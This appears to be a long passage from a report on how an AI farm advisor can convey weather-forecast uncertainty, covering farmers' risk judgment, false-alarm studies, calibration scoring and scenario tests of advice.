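The most useful lesson from Telangana is that an AI advisor should ask what the farmer expects before giving the forecast, because a farmer who hears the forecast first may simply repeat it. Aitken and colleagues judge forecasts against a model of what farmers already believe, but a single model can't represent neighbours whose expectations differ by weeks. The advisor can ask, "When do you think the lasting rains will start this year?", which takes a few seconds to answer.

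The advisor can then explain what the forecast changes. In May 2022, someone who had expected rain at the end of May might have heard:

> The forecast puts the first monsoon rain between 11 and 19 June, about two weeks later than you expected. It has been right to within a week about 3 times in 4, though most of that record comes from tests on past seasons. A two-week delay usually lowers rice yields by only about 2% across a district, so I wouldn't give up much land because of it. A dry spell is likely from 20 to 29 June, so I suggest checking with me before you sow on the first rain. This forecast doesn't cover floods later in the season.

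A neighbour who had expected rain in July should hear that the season will probably be longer than planned and may leave time for a crop such as cotton. The flood warning matters more to this farmer, who may be about to spend a lot more.

The advisor should also ask what the farmer has already bought. Amir Jina, one of the Telangana researchers, says in the University of Chicago's article that once the rain starts, it can be too late to change crops, plant more land or take a job in the city. By then, the forecast can help farmers choose a sowing date but not make the larger choices that the Telangana farmers changed. If a chatbot only answers questions, farmers will often ask them after the soil is already wet, so its operator should contact farmers before they buy seed and fertilizer.

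Contacting farmers early usually means giving them a less certain forecast. If they buy seed six weeks before the rains and the local forecast has skill only two weeks ahead, the advisor can offer just a base rate when they buy. It might suggest buying a variety that they can sow early or late, or buying some of the seed now and the rest when a better forecast comes, if the dealer is likely to have any left.

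## How past seasons and missed forecasts change the way farmers judge risk

Before receiving a forecast, neighbours in the Telangana trial disagreed by weeks about when the rain would come. Farmers learn about weather risk mostly from the seasons they have lived through, and they learn about an advisor the same way. A farmer who acted on a forecast that turned out wrong may ignore the next one, even if both were well calibrated.

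### Learning the odds from a few seasons

People who learn about a risk from experience often act as if a rare event were less likely than it is. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students in Israel choices between pairs of gambles. Half of the students read the odds. The others could press two buttons on a screen as often as they liked to see what each paid, before choosing one for real money.

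One of the choices resembles a farmer's decision about whether to pay for a precaution. The students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better on average, and 64% of the students who had read the odds chose it, compared with 28% of those who had learned them by pressing buttons.

The students who pressed buttons typically stopped after about 15 presses. In such a small sample, a rare event usually turns up less often than its true chance implies, and it did for 78% of these students. When the rare outcome was bad, 92% of those who had seen it less often than expected chose the gamble that carried it, compared with 50% of those who had seen it at least as often as expected. Hertwig and colleagues also examined a second possible cause, that people give too much weight to what they saw last.

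A farmer's own seasons are a small sample. If a storm ruins the harvest one year in ten, about 35% of farmers with ten seasons behind them will never have seen it happen. Neighbours share the same weather, so a whole village may have been lucky together, and asking around won't correct a farmer who underestimates the risk. Just after a storm, farmers are likely to overestimate it. A farmer who goes by the last three seasons, one of which was ruined, will put the risk at one in three.

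Psychologists disagree about how much sampling error explains people's neglect of rare events. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) describe Craig Fox and Liat Hadar's suggestion that people neglect these events because they have seen too few of them, but argue that this isn't the whole explanation. If farmers have only seen too few seasons, a longer rainfall record should correct their judgment. If they still give rare events too little weight after seeing enough of them, the advisor will also need to explain what the risk means for the decision.

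Memory can distort the sample further. In the 1990s, the psychologist Elke Weber asked farmers in Illinois to recall the weather of recent growing seasons. Those who believed the climate was changing remembered trends that fit this belief, while those who believed it was stable remembered stable weather.

In *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making*, Hansen, Marx and Weber (2004) explored the contrast between experience and statistics with farmers in Argentina and Florida, using materials that included a chart of past rainfall next to the matching probability graph. An advisor could make a similar comparison on the phone: "You've farmed here for eight years and seen one long dry spell in June. The gauge near you has 30 years of records, and nine of those years had one." The farmer can then see why the advisor's figure is higher than their own.

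### Losses, and judging a choice by its result

Many people also dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size, which psychologists call loss aversion. A common estimate is that losses count about twice as much. In the planting example, a farmer who thinks of the $380 from waiting as the normal result will see sowing today as a chance to gain $120 or lose $280. If losses count double, the threshold for waiting is

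120 / (120 + 2 × 280) = 18%,

compared with 30% for a risk-neutral farmer.

But the result depends on what the farmer regards as normal. Someone who expects the $500 of a good early crop will see waiting as a certain loss of $120 and sowing as a possible loss of $400. Both are losses, so counting losses double leaves the threshold at 30%. Players in the road-salting game also faced only losses, and they took too many risks. An advisor can therefore change a farmer's choice by describing waiting as "giving up $120" or as "making sure of $380". It is safer to give the results of both choices in money, for a good season and a bad one.

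Some evidence links loss aversion to real farm decisions. In *Time to Change What to Sow*, the economist Elaine Liu (2013) measured loss aversion among Chinese cotton farmers in an experiment and found that the more loss-averse farmers had been slower to adopt an insect-resistant variety. If a farmer has already said at what odds they would wait, an advisor shouldn't lower that threshold to account for loss aversion, because the farmer's answer already includes their dislike of losses and the adjustment would count it twice.

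People also judge a decision by its outcome, even when the person deciding could not have known it in advance. In Jonathan Baron and John Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), students rated the same medical decision as better when the patient recovered than when the patient died. There is less evidence from farmers, but they could judge sowing decisions the same way. At a 22% risk of a dry spell, sowing the whole field is the better choice for the neighbour with a shop, but it will look like a mistake in 22 seasons out of 100.

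### False alarms in a game with coffee farmers

The most direct evidence on how farmers react to a missed forecast comes from *Weathering Climate Change* (Surendra, Cole and Harigaya, 2025), in which 1,212 coffee growers in Karnataka, southern India, played two games for small amounts of money. In the first, the farmer helped an imaginary trader choose between two markets. A tea seller, for example, does better in the rain, so the farmer should choose the market with the higher chance of rain. The farmer then staked one to five points on the choice.

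The computer drew the weather from the stated odds, so a 60% forecast of rain came true 60% of the time. One miss therefore gave farmers no good reason to trust the next forecast less. They did anyway:

| First game | After a forecast that came true | Change after one that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the better market | 88% | About 3 points lower |
| Points staked | 4.2 | 0.2 to 0.3 lower |
| Score for the round | 3.2 | About 0.4 lower |

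Farmers may have staked less because they had just lost points, rather than because they distrusted the forecast. Losing points wouldn't explain why they chose the worse market more often, although this effect is small.

The game's feedback also separated the quality of a decision from its result. A farmer who had chosen well but been unlucky was told, "You provided good advice, but it did not end up raining that day!" The missed forecast still affected the next round. Every player got this kind of feedback, so the effect might have been larger without it.

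In the second game, farmers decided whether to irrigate coffee plants or apply fertilizer. They were less likely to expect the forecast rain if they had recently seen a false alarm, according to PxD, which ran the research with a Harvard economist. After the games, the researchers asked farmers how much they would pay for a real forecast service, using a method that rewards honest answers. Farmers offered about 26 rupees a month on average. Those who had seen any false alarm in the games offered 2.7 rupees less, or about a tenth.

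Teaching farmers about probability did little to prevent this. Before playing, 351 of them watched a video that explained what a percentage chance means. PxD reported in 2024 that they did better at first, but the benefit shrank once they had experienced false alarms. Their total score was 1.4 points higher, on an average of about 71, but the 2025 paper finds that this effect was not significant. The lesson may also have reduced what farmers would pay for forecasts by about 2 rupees a month, possibly because people value a forecast a little less when they understand that it can fail, though the evidence for a reduction is weak.

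### False alarms on a real phone service

The team also studied the phone service that PxD launched for coffee growers in 2024. It sent forecasts to 27,120 farmers by automated call every five days, while a separate comparison group got none. Randomly chosen villages heard a percentage chance of rain and an expected amount, and others heard only the amount.

Surendra and colleagues counted a false alarm whenever the chance of rain was above 50% and none fell. By that definition, a perfectly calibrated 60% forecast produces a false alarm four times in ten. Farmers answered about 61% of calls after a correct forecast. After a false alarm, they answered between 4.5 and 9 percentage points fewer, depending on the analysis. After rain that the service had not forecast, they answered about 3 points fewer. The paper's introduction puts the drop after a false alarm at 15%, which is the 9-point estimate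 as a share of 61%.

In a phone survey of about 500 users of a forecast service, 54% of those whose last forecast had been correct said they had recently relied on the service for a farm decision. The share was 14.5 points lower among those whose last forecast had been a false alarm. The two groups reported similar trust, but trust was lower in the false-alarm group when false alarms also included forecasts that overestimated the rain.

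The drop in answered calls was larger among farmers with more at stake. It was 3 points larger for risk-averse farmers and 5 points larger for those growing arabica, which is more sensitive to weather than robusta, the other main variety. But where rainfall had varied most since 2000, the drop was only about 6 points, compared with 11 elsewhere. Farmers used to erratic weather may be more forgiving when forecasts are wrong, or may need forecasts more.

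Early misses did the most damage. Among farmers who had received at least one wrong forecast in their first five calls, a later false alarm cut answering by 12.9 points. Among those whose first five forecasts had all been right, it cut answering by 8.3 points. Surendra and colleagues describe the process with a simple rule for updating trust after forecast number *t*:

new trust = (1 − θ/t) × old trust + (θ/t) × result,

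where the result is 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one, and θ sets how fast people learn. In their illustration, θ is 0.2 and trust starts at 0.5. A miss on the first forecast lowers trust by a fifth, to 0.4, while a miss on the tenth lowers it by only 2%.

The amount of data makes these results look more certain than they are. The main analysis includes over 340,000 calls, but they come from only 21 forecast areas, and everybody in an area got the same forecast and much the same weather. The researchers allowed for this in their statistics, but a few unusual weeks in a few places could still have influenced the estimates.

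The team also tried explaining uncertainty through an extra call to some villages every two weeks from August to October. Farmers heard that an 80% chance of rain means rain 8 times out of 10, and that forecasts will sometimes be wrong. Those who got these calls reacted slightly less to wrong forecasts, but they answered about 3 percentage points fewer of their calls overall, probably because they were tired of the phone ringing. By the paper's estimates, the drop in answered calls would outweigh the benefit even if every forecast were wrong. An advisor that explains the odds within a conversation would avoid this problem, but nobody has tested whether the explanation would then help.

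### Whether a stated probability softens the cry-wolf effect

Psychologists call the loss of trust after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. The obvious remedy is to warn less often. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested this remedy in the later road-salting experiment by varying the threshold at which a computer program recommended salting. The best strategy was to salt when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights.

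| Program recommended salting at | False alarms | Freezes without a warning | Average loss, advice only | Average loss, advice and percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 warnings | 0 | $164 | $108 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 warnings | 2 | $130 | $71 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 warnings | 6 | $113 | $74 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 warnings | 11 | $122 | $77 |

Students without any advice lost $164 per decision compared with the best possible choices. Among those who saw only the recommendation, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to their decisions or to how often they followed the advice. Students who also saw the percentage made better decisions and followed the advice more often.

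Students trusted the forecasts more as false alarms became rarer, even when the program failed to warn of 11 of 18 freezes. An operator could therefore win farmers' trust by warning them too seldom, which means that a rise in trust is not evidence that the advice has improved.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found a similar benefit from probabilities. In their main study, 240 American students decided 100 times whether to pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. For some the cost was 25 tokens, so paying was usually best, and for others it was 75, so taking the risk was usually best. The test was whether a forecast could persuade them to do the opposite when the odds called for it:

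| Forecast | Followed it when the cost was 75 | Followed it when the cost was 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 88% | 94% |
| Recommendation | 62% | 68% |
| Both | 82% | 91% |

False alarms made students in all three groups less willing to depart from their usual choice, even though the instructions had warned them that good advice could turn out badly. The effect was larger when students saw only a recommendation. In a second study, Bolton and Katok also explained how they had calculated the advice, but this did not work as well as giving the probability.

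Unlike the road-salting studies, this experiment also compared giving a probability alone with giving a probability and a recommendation. The differences weren't statistically significant, so a recommendation added little in a game where everybody knows the costs. Farmers rarely know their costs so exactly, and may gain more from a recommendation.

The Indian phone service didn't show the same protection. After a false alarm, the answer rate fell by 9.8 percentage points in villages that heard percentages and by 8.3 in those that heard only an amount of rain, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One explanation is that answering the phone measures interest in the service, while the students' choices measured whether they followed a particular forecast. Another is that the percentage calls also gave an expected amount, which farmers may have remembered as a promise.

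Farmers were also still finding out whether the new service was any good, and in that position a miss is real evidence. Suppose a new user thinks it equally likely that a service's 70% forecasts are calibrated or that they are worthless, with rain following only half the time. One miss lowers the chance that they are calibrated from 50% to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 38%.

If the user had first seen 20 of these forecasts, 14 of them correct, that chance would have been 84%, and the next miss would lower it only to 76%. Some reactions that look irrational are therefore reasonable caution from people who haven't seen the forecasts' record, and an advisor can show it to them.

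### Three forecasts that missed

In early 1977 the US Bureau of Reclamation forecast a severe shortage of irrigation water in Washington State's Yakima Valley. It expected farmers with senior water rights to get 98% of their usual supply and those with junior rights to get as little as 6%. Farmers spent heavily to drill wells, move crops and lease water from one another. Far more water turned out to be available than the forecast had implied (Michael Glantz, *Consequences and Responsibilities in Drought Forecasting*, 1982).

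The main fault at Yakima was in the forecast, which was much too low. Farmers understood it and acted on it sensibly. Better communication could still have reduced their losses, because a single figure such as 6% doesn't tell farmers how likely a better supply is. Farmers deciding whether to pay for a well need to know how likely they are to need it.

In Australia, communication was a larger part of the problem. The Bureau of Meteorology declared an El Niño on 19 September 2023, during what became the country's driest September on record. Many farmers sold cattle and sheep, and prices, already falling, dropped further. Heavy rain fell across much of the east from November, and some farmers who had sold regretted it.

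An El Niño declaration describes the state of the Pacific and the atmosphere above it, and isn't a forecast for a particular farm. El Niño also usually has a weaker influence on Australian rain in summer than in spring, so a farmer who treated the declaration as a forecast of a dry summer had misunderstood it. But clearer wording wouldn't have prevented every livestock sale, because the bureau's rainfall outlooks had also leaned towards dry weather. The declaration didn't cause every sale either, since pastures were dry and herds had grown during several wet years.

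In 2026, India's forecast was for the monsoon to reach Kerala on 26 May, but it came on 4 June, nine days later than forecast. A farmer who had ignored the forecast and relied on the usual date of 1 June would have been wrong by only three days. The forecast was plainly poor that year, though one year can't show that the usual date is the better guide.

The communication fault was giving a margin of "four days" without stating how often the monsoon arrives outside it. If a farmer in central India asks why anyone should believe the forecasts after the missed one for Kerala, the advisor can add that the monsoon's arrival date in Kerala is a poor guide to rain in central India.

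### What to say before the decision, and after it

Before the farmer acts on a forecast, the advisor should explain that it can fail, because afterwards the same explanation sounds like an excuse. The advisor should use a miss rate that matches the decision. When Surendra and colleagues offered the coffee service, they told farmers that its forecasts had correctly predicted rain 92% of the time in one district and 96% in the other. In a wet season, when some rain falls in most weeks, even a forecaster who always predicts rain would score well on that measure. Farmers also learn little from it about how often a 60% forecast will fail.

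For sowing, the advisor could say, "If you sow every time I give you odds like these, you can expect to lose the young plants about 2 times in 10. Could you manage if this is one of those times?" The advisor may also learn from the answer that it has set the farmer's threshold too high.

The record that the operator keeps in case of complaints is useful here too, if it includes what the farmer decided to do. People tend to remember having expected whatever happened, and the record lets the advisor review the decision using only what was known at the time:

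| Decision at a 22% risk | If the rain continues | If a dry spell comes |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour with a shop (27% threshold) sows everything | Good decision, good result | Good decision, bad result |
| Farmer with no other income (17% threshold) sows everything | Poor decision, good result | Poor decision, bad result |

Farmers will mostly complain about decisions that turned out badly. The advisor should also look for poor decisions that turned out well, because a farmer who took too large a risk and had a good result is likely to take it again.

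Suppose the neighbour with the shop followed the advice and sowed the whole field, and the rain then stopped. The figures in this message are invented:

> I'm sorry about your young plants. The gauge near you has recorded no useful rain for 12 days. You can still sow until about 5 July. You told me in June that you had no spare seed. Could you get some now? A new forecast comes on Wednesday, and I'd look at it before paying for seed. On 10 June I said a long dry spell comes in about 22 out of 100 seasons like this one, and I suggested sowing the whole field. In past years, when this forecast gave about 22 in 100, a dry spell followed about 21 times in 100. With your income from the shop, I'd suggest the same again at those odds. But if you tell me this loss has hurt your family more than you expected, I'll suggest holding some seed back next year.

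The message starts with what the farmer can still do because that is the urgent decision. The sentence about past years is essential because without it the advisor could excuse any failure by saying the chance was never zero. If the operator's records show that dry spells followed 35% of the time, the advisor should admit its odds were too low.

A mistake by the advisor needs a different reply:

> I gave you the wrong odds on 10 June. That was my mistake, not bad luck with the weather. I used the forecast for the next block, which was 22 in 100. Yours was 41 in 100, and I should have told you to wait. I'm sorry.

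None of the experiments described here tested a follow-up message like these, or compared farmers who had heard an accurate miss rate beforehand with farmers who hadn't. The closest evidence is discouraging. Telling coffee farmers that they had chosen well didn't stop a missed forecast from affecting their next choice, and explaining uncertainty in extra calls put some of them off the service. But both were standard messages that didn't address a farmer's own field or offer a next step. Until someone tests a personal version, an operator should add the review to a conversation the farmer is already having, and make separate calls only when there is still time to sow again.

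Seasonal forecasts also build a track record slowly. The coffee farmers heard their first five forecasts within a month, while someone who asks only about the start of the rains would need five years to hear as many. An advisor that also forecasts rain for the next few days can give farmers a record to judge sooner. It should keep the two records separate, because being right about Thursday's rain doesn't show that it can predict a dry spell three weeks away.

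## How to measure whether the AI conveys uncertainty well

An operator has to check whether the advisor's stated probabilities match what happens, whether farmers understand them, whether the resulting decisions suit each farmer, and whether the advice changes what farmers do. These need separate tests, because an advisor can pass one and fail another. The operator can't rely on how much farmers trust the advisor, because people may also trust one that warns them too rarely.

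### Stated probabilities

The usual starting point is a reliability diagram. To make one, the operator groups past forecasts by stated probability, then plots each group's average probability against how often the event happened. If the advisor is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. If it is overconfident, events it called very likely happen less often than stated, and events it called very unlikely happen more often.

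The reliability diagram can make a useless forecast look good. If an advisor gives the 30% base rate every year, its only point falls exactly on the diagonal. Aitken and colleagues therefore add a histogram of how often each model gives each probability.

A formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973 measures the two qualities separately:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

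Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often the event happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between how often the event happened in each group and the overall base rate, so it is high when the advisor separates risky years from safe ones. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. The table uses the earlier example of 100 seasons with 30 dry spells and adds an advisor that exaggerates, saying 2% when the true chance is 10% and 90% when it is 60%.

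| Advisor | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (30% every year) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Calibrated (10% or 60%) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Exaggerating (2% or 90%) | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

An operator can fix the exaggerating advisor by changing its 90% forecasts to 60% and its 2% forecasts to 10%, but the constant advisor needs better forecasts.

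AI researchers often report only a calibration error. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated answers to 100,000 questions and found that a method giving every answer 50% confidence had a calibration error of zero. A low calibration error therefore means little without a measure of resolution.

Averages can also hide errors in opposite directions. An advisor whose probabilities are too high one week ahead and too low three weeks ahead may look calibrated overall. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting the average stated probability minus the observed frequency at each stage of a task. For a farm advisor, it makes sense to report this difference by lead time, region and language.

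In small groups of forecasts, the predicted probabilities can differ from the observed frequencies by chance, even when the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues allow for this by simulating a calibrated forecaster with the same amount of data. In one of their tests, the calibration error at the worst step was 2.3 times the overall figure, but the simulated forecaster did at least as badly 45% of the time.

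Forecasts of a date need another score, because the Brier score ignores how far off a forecast was. Suppose the rains start in week 3:

| Forecast | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Brier score, summed over weeks | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly one week early | 10% | 60% | 20% | 10% | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| Mostly two weeks early | 60% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 1.02 | 0.86 |

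The ranked probability score uses the forecast chance that the rains have started by the end of each week. For the top forecast, those chances are 10%, 70%, 90% and 100%, while the correct values are 0%, 0%, 100% and 100%. The score is the sum of the squared differences, 0.1² + 0.7² + 0.1² + 0² = 0.51, and lower is better.

The choice of score affects how impressive a forecast looks. From 2000 to 2024, the blended monsoon forecasts improved on the fixed base rate by 5–10% on the Brier score but by 20–25% on the ranked probability score. Aitken and colleagues also report the AUC, the chance that the forecast gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen week when the rains began than to a randomly chosen week when they didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, but the fixed base rate already scores 0.81, so an operator could advertise an AUC of 0.81 for a table of past dates. The AUC also doesn't fall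 when an advisor exaggerates its probabilities, as long as their order stays the same.

Whichever scoring method they use, operators should score the sentence the farmer received, not the figure in the database. They should also count replies that contain no number. Otherwise, an advisor that gives odds only in easy seasons will look better than one that always gives them.

### How many seasons a test needs

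Suppose events to which an advisor gives 80% actually happen 65% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this error at the usual 5% significance level, an operator needs about

[(1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / (0.80 − 0.65)]² ≈ 63 outcomes.

All 63 must follow forecasts of about 80%, and they must be independent. Neighbouring farms in the same season are not. If the outcomes on *m* farms have a correlation of *r* with one another, they provide about as much information as

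m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent farms. With a correlation of 0.9, 1,000 farms in one district count as 1.1. Spreading the test over a country helps less than one might hope. Aitken and colleagues trained their model on 32 areas. If the correlation between areas were 0.3, a season would provide about three independent outcomes, and the test would take about 20 seasons even if every area got an 80% forecast every year.

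An operator can't wait that long, so it has to test the forecast on past seasons. Masiwal and colleagues ran AI weather models on 1965–1978 and 2019–2024, which gave them 20 seasons mostly outside the models' training data. When estimating the margin of error, the operator should resample whole seasons, not single farms. Lin and colleagues similarly resample whole runs of AI agents, because all the steps in a run share one outcome. They also refit any correction to the probabilities in each resample, which roughly doubled the width of the margin of error for the corrected estimates in their experiment.

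The language model's part is much quicker to test. An operator can check whether the model reports a retrieved 22% to the farmer as 22% without waiting for the weather, so it can run thousands of conversations in a day.

### What the farmer understood

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a language model calibrated if people who read its text then give calibrated probabilities for related questions. A farm operator can apply this by asking, after a reply, "Out of 100 seasons like this one, in how many do you now expect a long dry spell?"

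If the advisor states a calibrated probability p and the farmer, when asked for the probability, answers r, the farmer's expected Brier score rises by (r − p)². The operator can measure this on the same day, and should score each farmer separately because errors can cancel in an average. If half the farmers take a 30% chance to mean 10% and the other half 50%, their average answer is exactly right, but the average squared gap is 0.04, two-thirds of the 0.06 that the calibrated advisor gained over the constant one.

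A farmer whose estimate differs from the advisor's may have understood the forecast but have reason to doubt it, as some farmers did in Telangana. The operator should therefore also ask, "What chance did the advisor give?" *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) makes a similar separation by asking people who read an AI's messages how likely it was to be right, how confident it seemed and what they would do next.

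Asking farmers whether they trust the advisor is less informative. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed 150 American online workers 20 rain forecasts each. The workers said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity and rated their trust in the forecast. Calibration cut the average error in the probabilities from about 9 percentage points to less than 1, but trust ratings were much the same for every version of the forecasts.

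The workers' plans followed the forecasts most closely when the researchers changed the calibrated numbers. People tend to give small chances too much weight and large ones too little, so the researchers made small chances smaller and large ones larger. Their formula would turn a 22% chance of a dry spell into about 16%. A farmer with no other income, whose action threshold is 17%, might then sow when waiting would be better. An operator that measured only how closely actions follow forecasts might choose the altered number, so it also has to check that number against the weather.

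Laboratory tests can also overstate what farmers will understand. *Learning to Trust* (2026) gave participants 50 trials with immediate feedback, so they could learn how far to rely on an AI's stated confidence. Farmers deciding when to sow get no such practice, so the operator should judge their understanding by their first answer, before any feedback.

### Whether the decisions suit the farmer

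Relative economic value measures how much a forecast saves users with different thresholds. Richardson used it in 2000 to assess the European Centre's ensemble forecasts. The formula is

value = (cost using the base rate − cost using the forecast) / (cost using the base rate − cost with a perfect forecast).

As *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a study of heavy-rain forecasts, explains, the value is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one no better than the base rate and negative for one that costs users more. For the three advisors above, assuming that protection prevents the whole loss, the values are:

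| Farmer's threshold | Constant | Calibrated | Exaggerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | −0.86 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | −0.44 |

If an advisor exaggerates by saying 90% when the true chance is 60%, farmers who act at a threshold near 50% still make the same choice. But exaggeration harms a grower who protects the crop whenever the risk is above 5%, because that grower leaves it unprotected when the advisor says 2% and the true chance is 10%. The exaggerating advisor still got a better Brier score than a forecast that always gives the base rate, so an average score can hide harm to particular farmers.

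The usual way of calculating economic value would not show this harm either. *MW-Nowcast* tries every probability at which a user might act and reports the highest value. This method gives the exaggerating advisor the same values as the calibrated one because it finds the best cutoff with hindsight, which farmers can't do. The operator should instead calculate value by assuming that each farmer acts on the number as stated.

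*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared the European Centre's conventional ensemble with an AI weather model on frost protection in Europe. At 15 days ahead, their overall temperature scores were similar. But decisions based on the AI model cost up to 15% less for hardy crops and up to 11% more for crops that mild cold can damage. The study covers one year and uses invented costs, so it doesn't settle which model is better, but it shows that an operator should test forecasts at its own users' thresholds.

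Raeth and Ludwig also compare the cost people expect based on a forecast with the actual cost. In the planting example, if an advisor puts the risk of a dry spell at 22%, the farmer expects sowing to earn an average of $412 a hectare. If dry spells actually follow 35% of the time, the average is $360.

An advisor that makes recommendations can also get the odds right and the advice wrong. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measure regret, the expected loss from not choosing the best action. They split it into the loss from a wrong probability and the loss from advice that doesn't fit the stated probability. The table applies this to a risk-neutral farmer with a threshold of 30% when the true risk is 22%:

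| Stated risk | Advice | Loss from wrong odds | Loss from advice that doesn't fit | Total loss per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | Sow | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 35% | Wait | $32 | $0 | $32 |
| 22% | Wait | $0 | $32 | $32 |
| 35% | Sow | $32 | −$32 | $0 |

In the last row, two mistakes cancel out. An operator that looked only at the advice would miss both, and they might not cancel for the next farmer.

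Sun and colleagues tested models on artificial problems with nine cost thresholds. On the simplest problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made no costly errors when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, its choices matched its odds only 87% to 90% of the time, even when the researchers gave it the probability. An operator that turns off reasoning to save money should let ordinary software compare the risk with the threshold.

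To measure regret for farm advice, the operator can simulate a few hundred farmers with different incomes, seed stocks and costs of waiting. Software calculates each farmer's best choice from the tested probability, and the operator compares that choice with the advisor's recommendation. For poor households, the operator should measure losses in guaranteed-income equivalents, because advice that raises average income can still leave these households worse off.

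Crop simulators can make the payoffs more realistic. *Agri-SCHOLAR* (2026) tests maize advice over 11 past seasons in two parts of South Asia, using only the data available on each decision date so that the advisor can't benefit from hindsight. However, 11 seasons is a small sample. The goals in the simulation also matter. One of the crop simulators in *AgriManager* (2026) offers four goals: yield, profit, careful water use, and careful nutrient use. None of them represents a household that must avoid one ruinous season.

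### A scenario test

Before any farmer uses the advisor, the operator can test it by keeping the forecast fixed and changing the rest of the conversation. The scenarios below start with the farmer who has one hectare, no other income and no spare seed. The forecast gives a 22% chance of a dry spell, and the payoffs are the same as in the planting example.

| What changes | Odds the advisor should give | Advice it should give |
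|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 in 100 | Sow about a third now |
| The farmer has $1,000 of other income | 22 in 100 | Sow everything now |
| The farmer says, "Just tell me yes or no" | 22 in 100 | Sow about a third now, in fewer words |
| The farmer says that all the neighbours are sowing | 22 in 100 | Sow about a third now |
| The farmer asks in Hindi, Telugu or Swahili | 22 in 100 | Sow about a third now |
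| The farmer hasn't mentioned income | 22 in 100 | Ask about income first |
| A new forecast gives 10% | 10 in 100 | Sow nearly everything now |
| The forecast is out of date | 22 in 100 only with its date and a warning | Fetch the new forecast, or say when it is due |
| There is no forecast, but the base rate is 30% | 30 in 100, from past years | Wait |
| There is no forecast or base rate | None | Describe the result of each choice in a good season and a dry one |

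The test needs both scenarios where the right answer changes and scenarios where it stays the same. An advisor that always said "22 in 100, sow about a third" would pass four of the ten scenarios.

Xia and colleagues found a similar weakness in how language models express confidence. They tested 11 models and ten ways of estimating confidence, using ten wordings of each instruction. On a set of questions about obscure facts, the models' stated confidence was off by 61 percentage points on average, yet rewording the instruction hardly changed it. It also hardly changed when the models gave a different answer to the same question, so steady confidence is not evidence of good judgment. The operator of a farm advisor could check whether its confidence changes when it gives a fungicide's drying time as six hours instead of two.

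That study used only mild rewordings in English, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". A farmer pressing for a yes is a harder test. In other languages, fluent speakers should check that the reply means the same thing as it does in English, since a word next to a correct number can change what the number means.

The scenario with no stated income resembles a test in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), which checks whether a model can identify when the cost of a false alarm, the cost of a missed event, or both are missing. If the event has a 30% chance, a false alarm costs 20 and a miss costs 80, the expected cost is 14 for acting and 24 for not acting. If either cost is missing, the model should say that it can't decide.

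A language model's answers to the same scenario can vary, so the operator should run every scenario repeatedly. If 300 independent runs produce no wrong probability, the true failure rate is probably below 1%. Runs with nearly identical wording provide less evidence. Software can check the numbers, but the advisor shouldn't grade its own advice, because models tend to be overconfident in their own answers.

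### What farm benchmarks score

Most published tests of farm advice measure whether a reply matches an expert's answer or contains the right facts. *AgriGPT* (2025) includes a benchmark of 12,780 items and scores replies by word overlap with a reference answer and by an AI judge. If the reference answer were "a 22% chance of a dry spell", a reply of "a 72% chance of a dry spell" would score almost as well as an exact match on word overlap alone. *MIRAGE* (2025) grades accuracy, relevance and completeness against an expert's reply. If the expert wrote "Sow now", an overconfident "Yes, sow today" could get full marks.

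The fact-checking by Singh and colleagues catches wrong doses, but checking against a list of correct facts can't show whether a probability such as 22% was right. General ratings are even less sensitive. In *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026), agronomists rated several language models very highly, with no statistically significant differences between them.

Some benchmarks leave out the questions where an advisor most needs to express doubt. *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (2026) began with 400 questions based on farmers' queries and excluded 100 because the annotators couldn't agree on which source answered them. That is reasonable for testing document search, but an operator testing how well an advisor conveys uncertainty should keep those questions and check whether the advisor asks for more details or says that experts disagree.

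*KrishokChat* (2026), a Bengali benchmark of nearly 86,000 items, comes closer. One part tests whether a model declines unsafe questions or asks for more information, and it also has 1,000 real questions from farmers. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) also proposes testing whether models refuse high-risk requests. Declining to give a pesticide dose is a different skill from giving the odds of a dry spell, so an operator would need to add the scenario test to either benchmark.

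### Whether farmers change what they do

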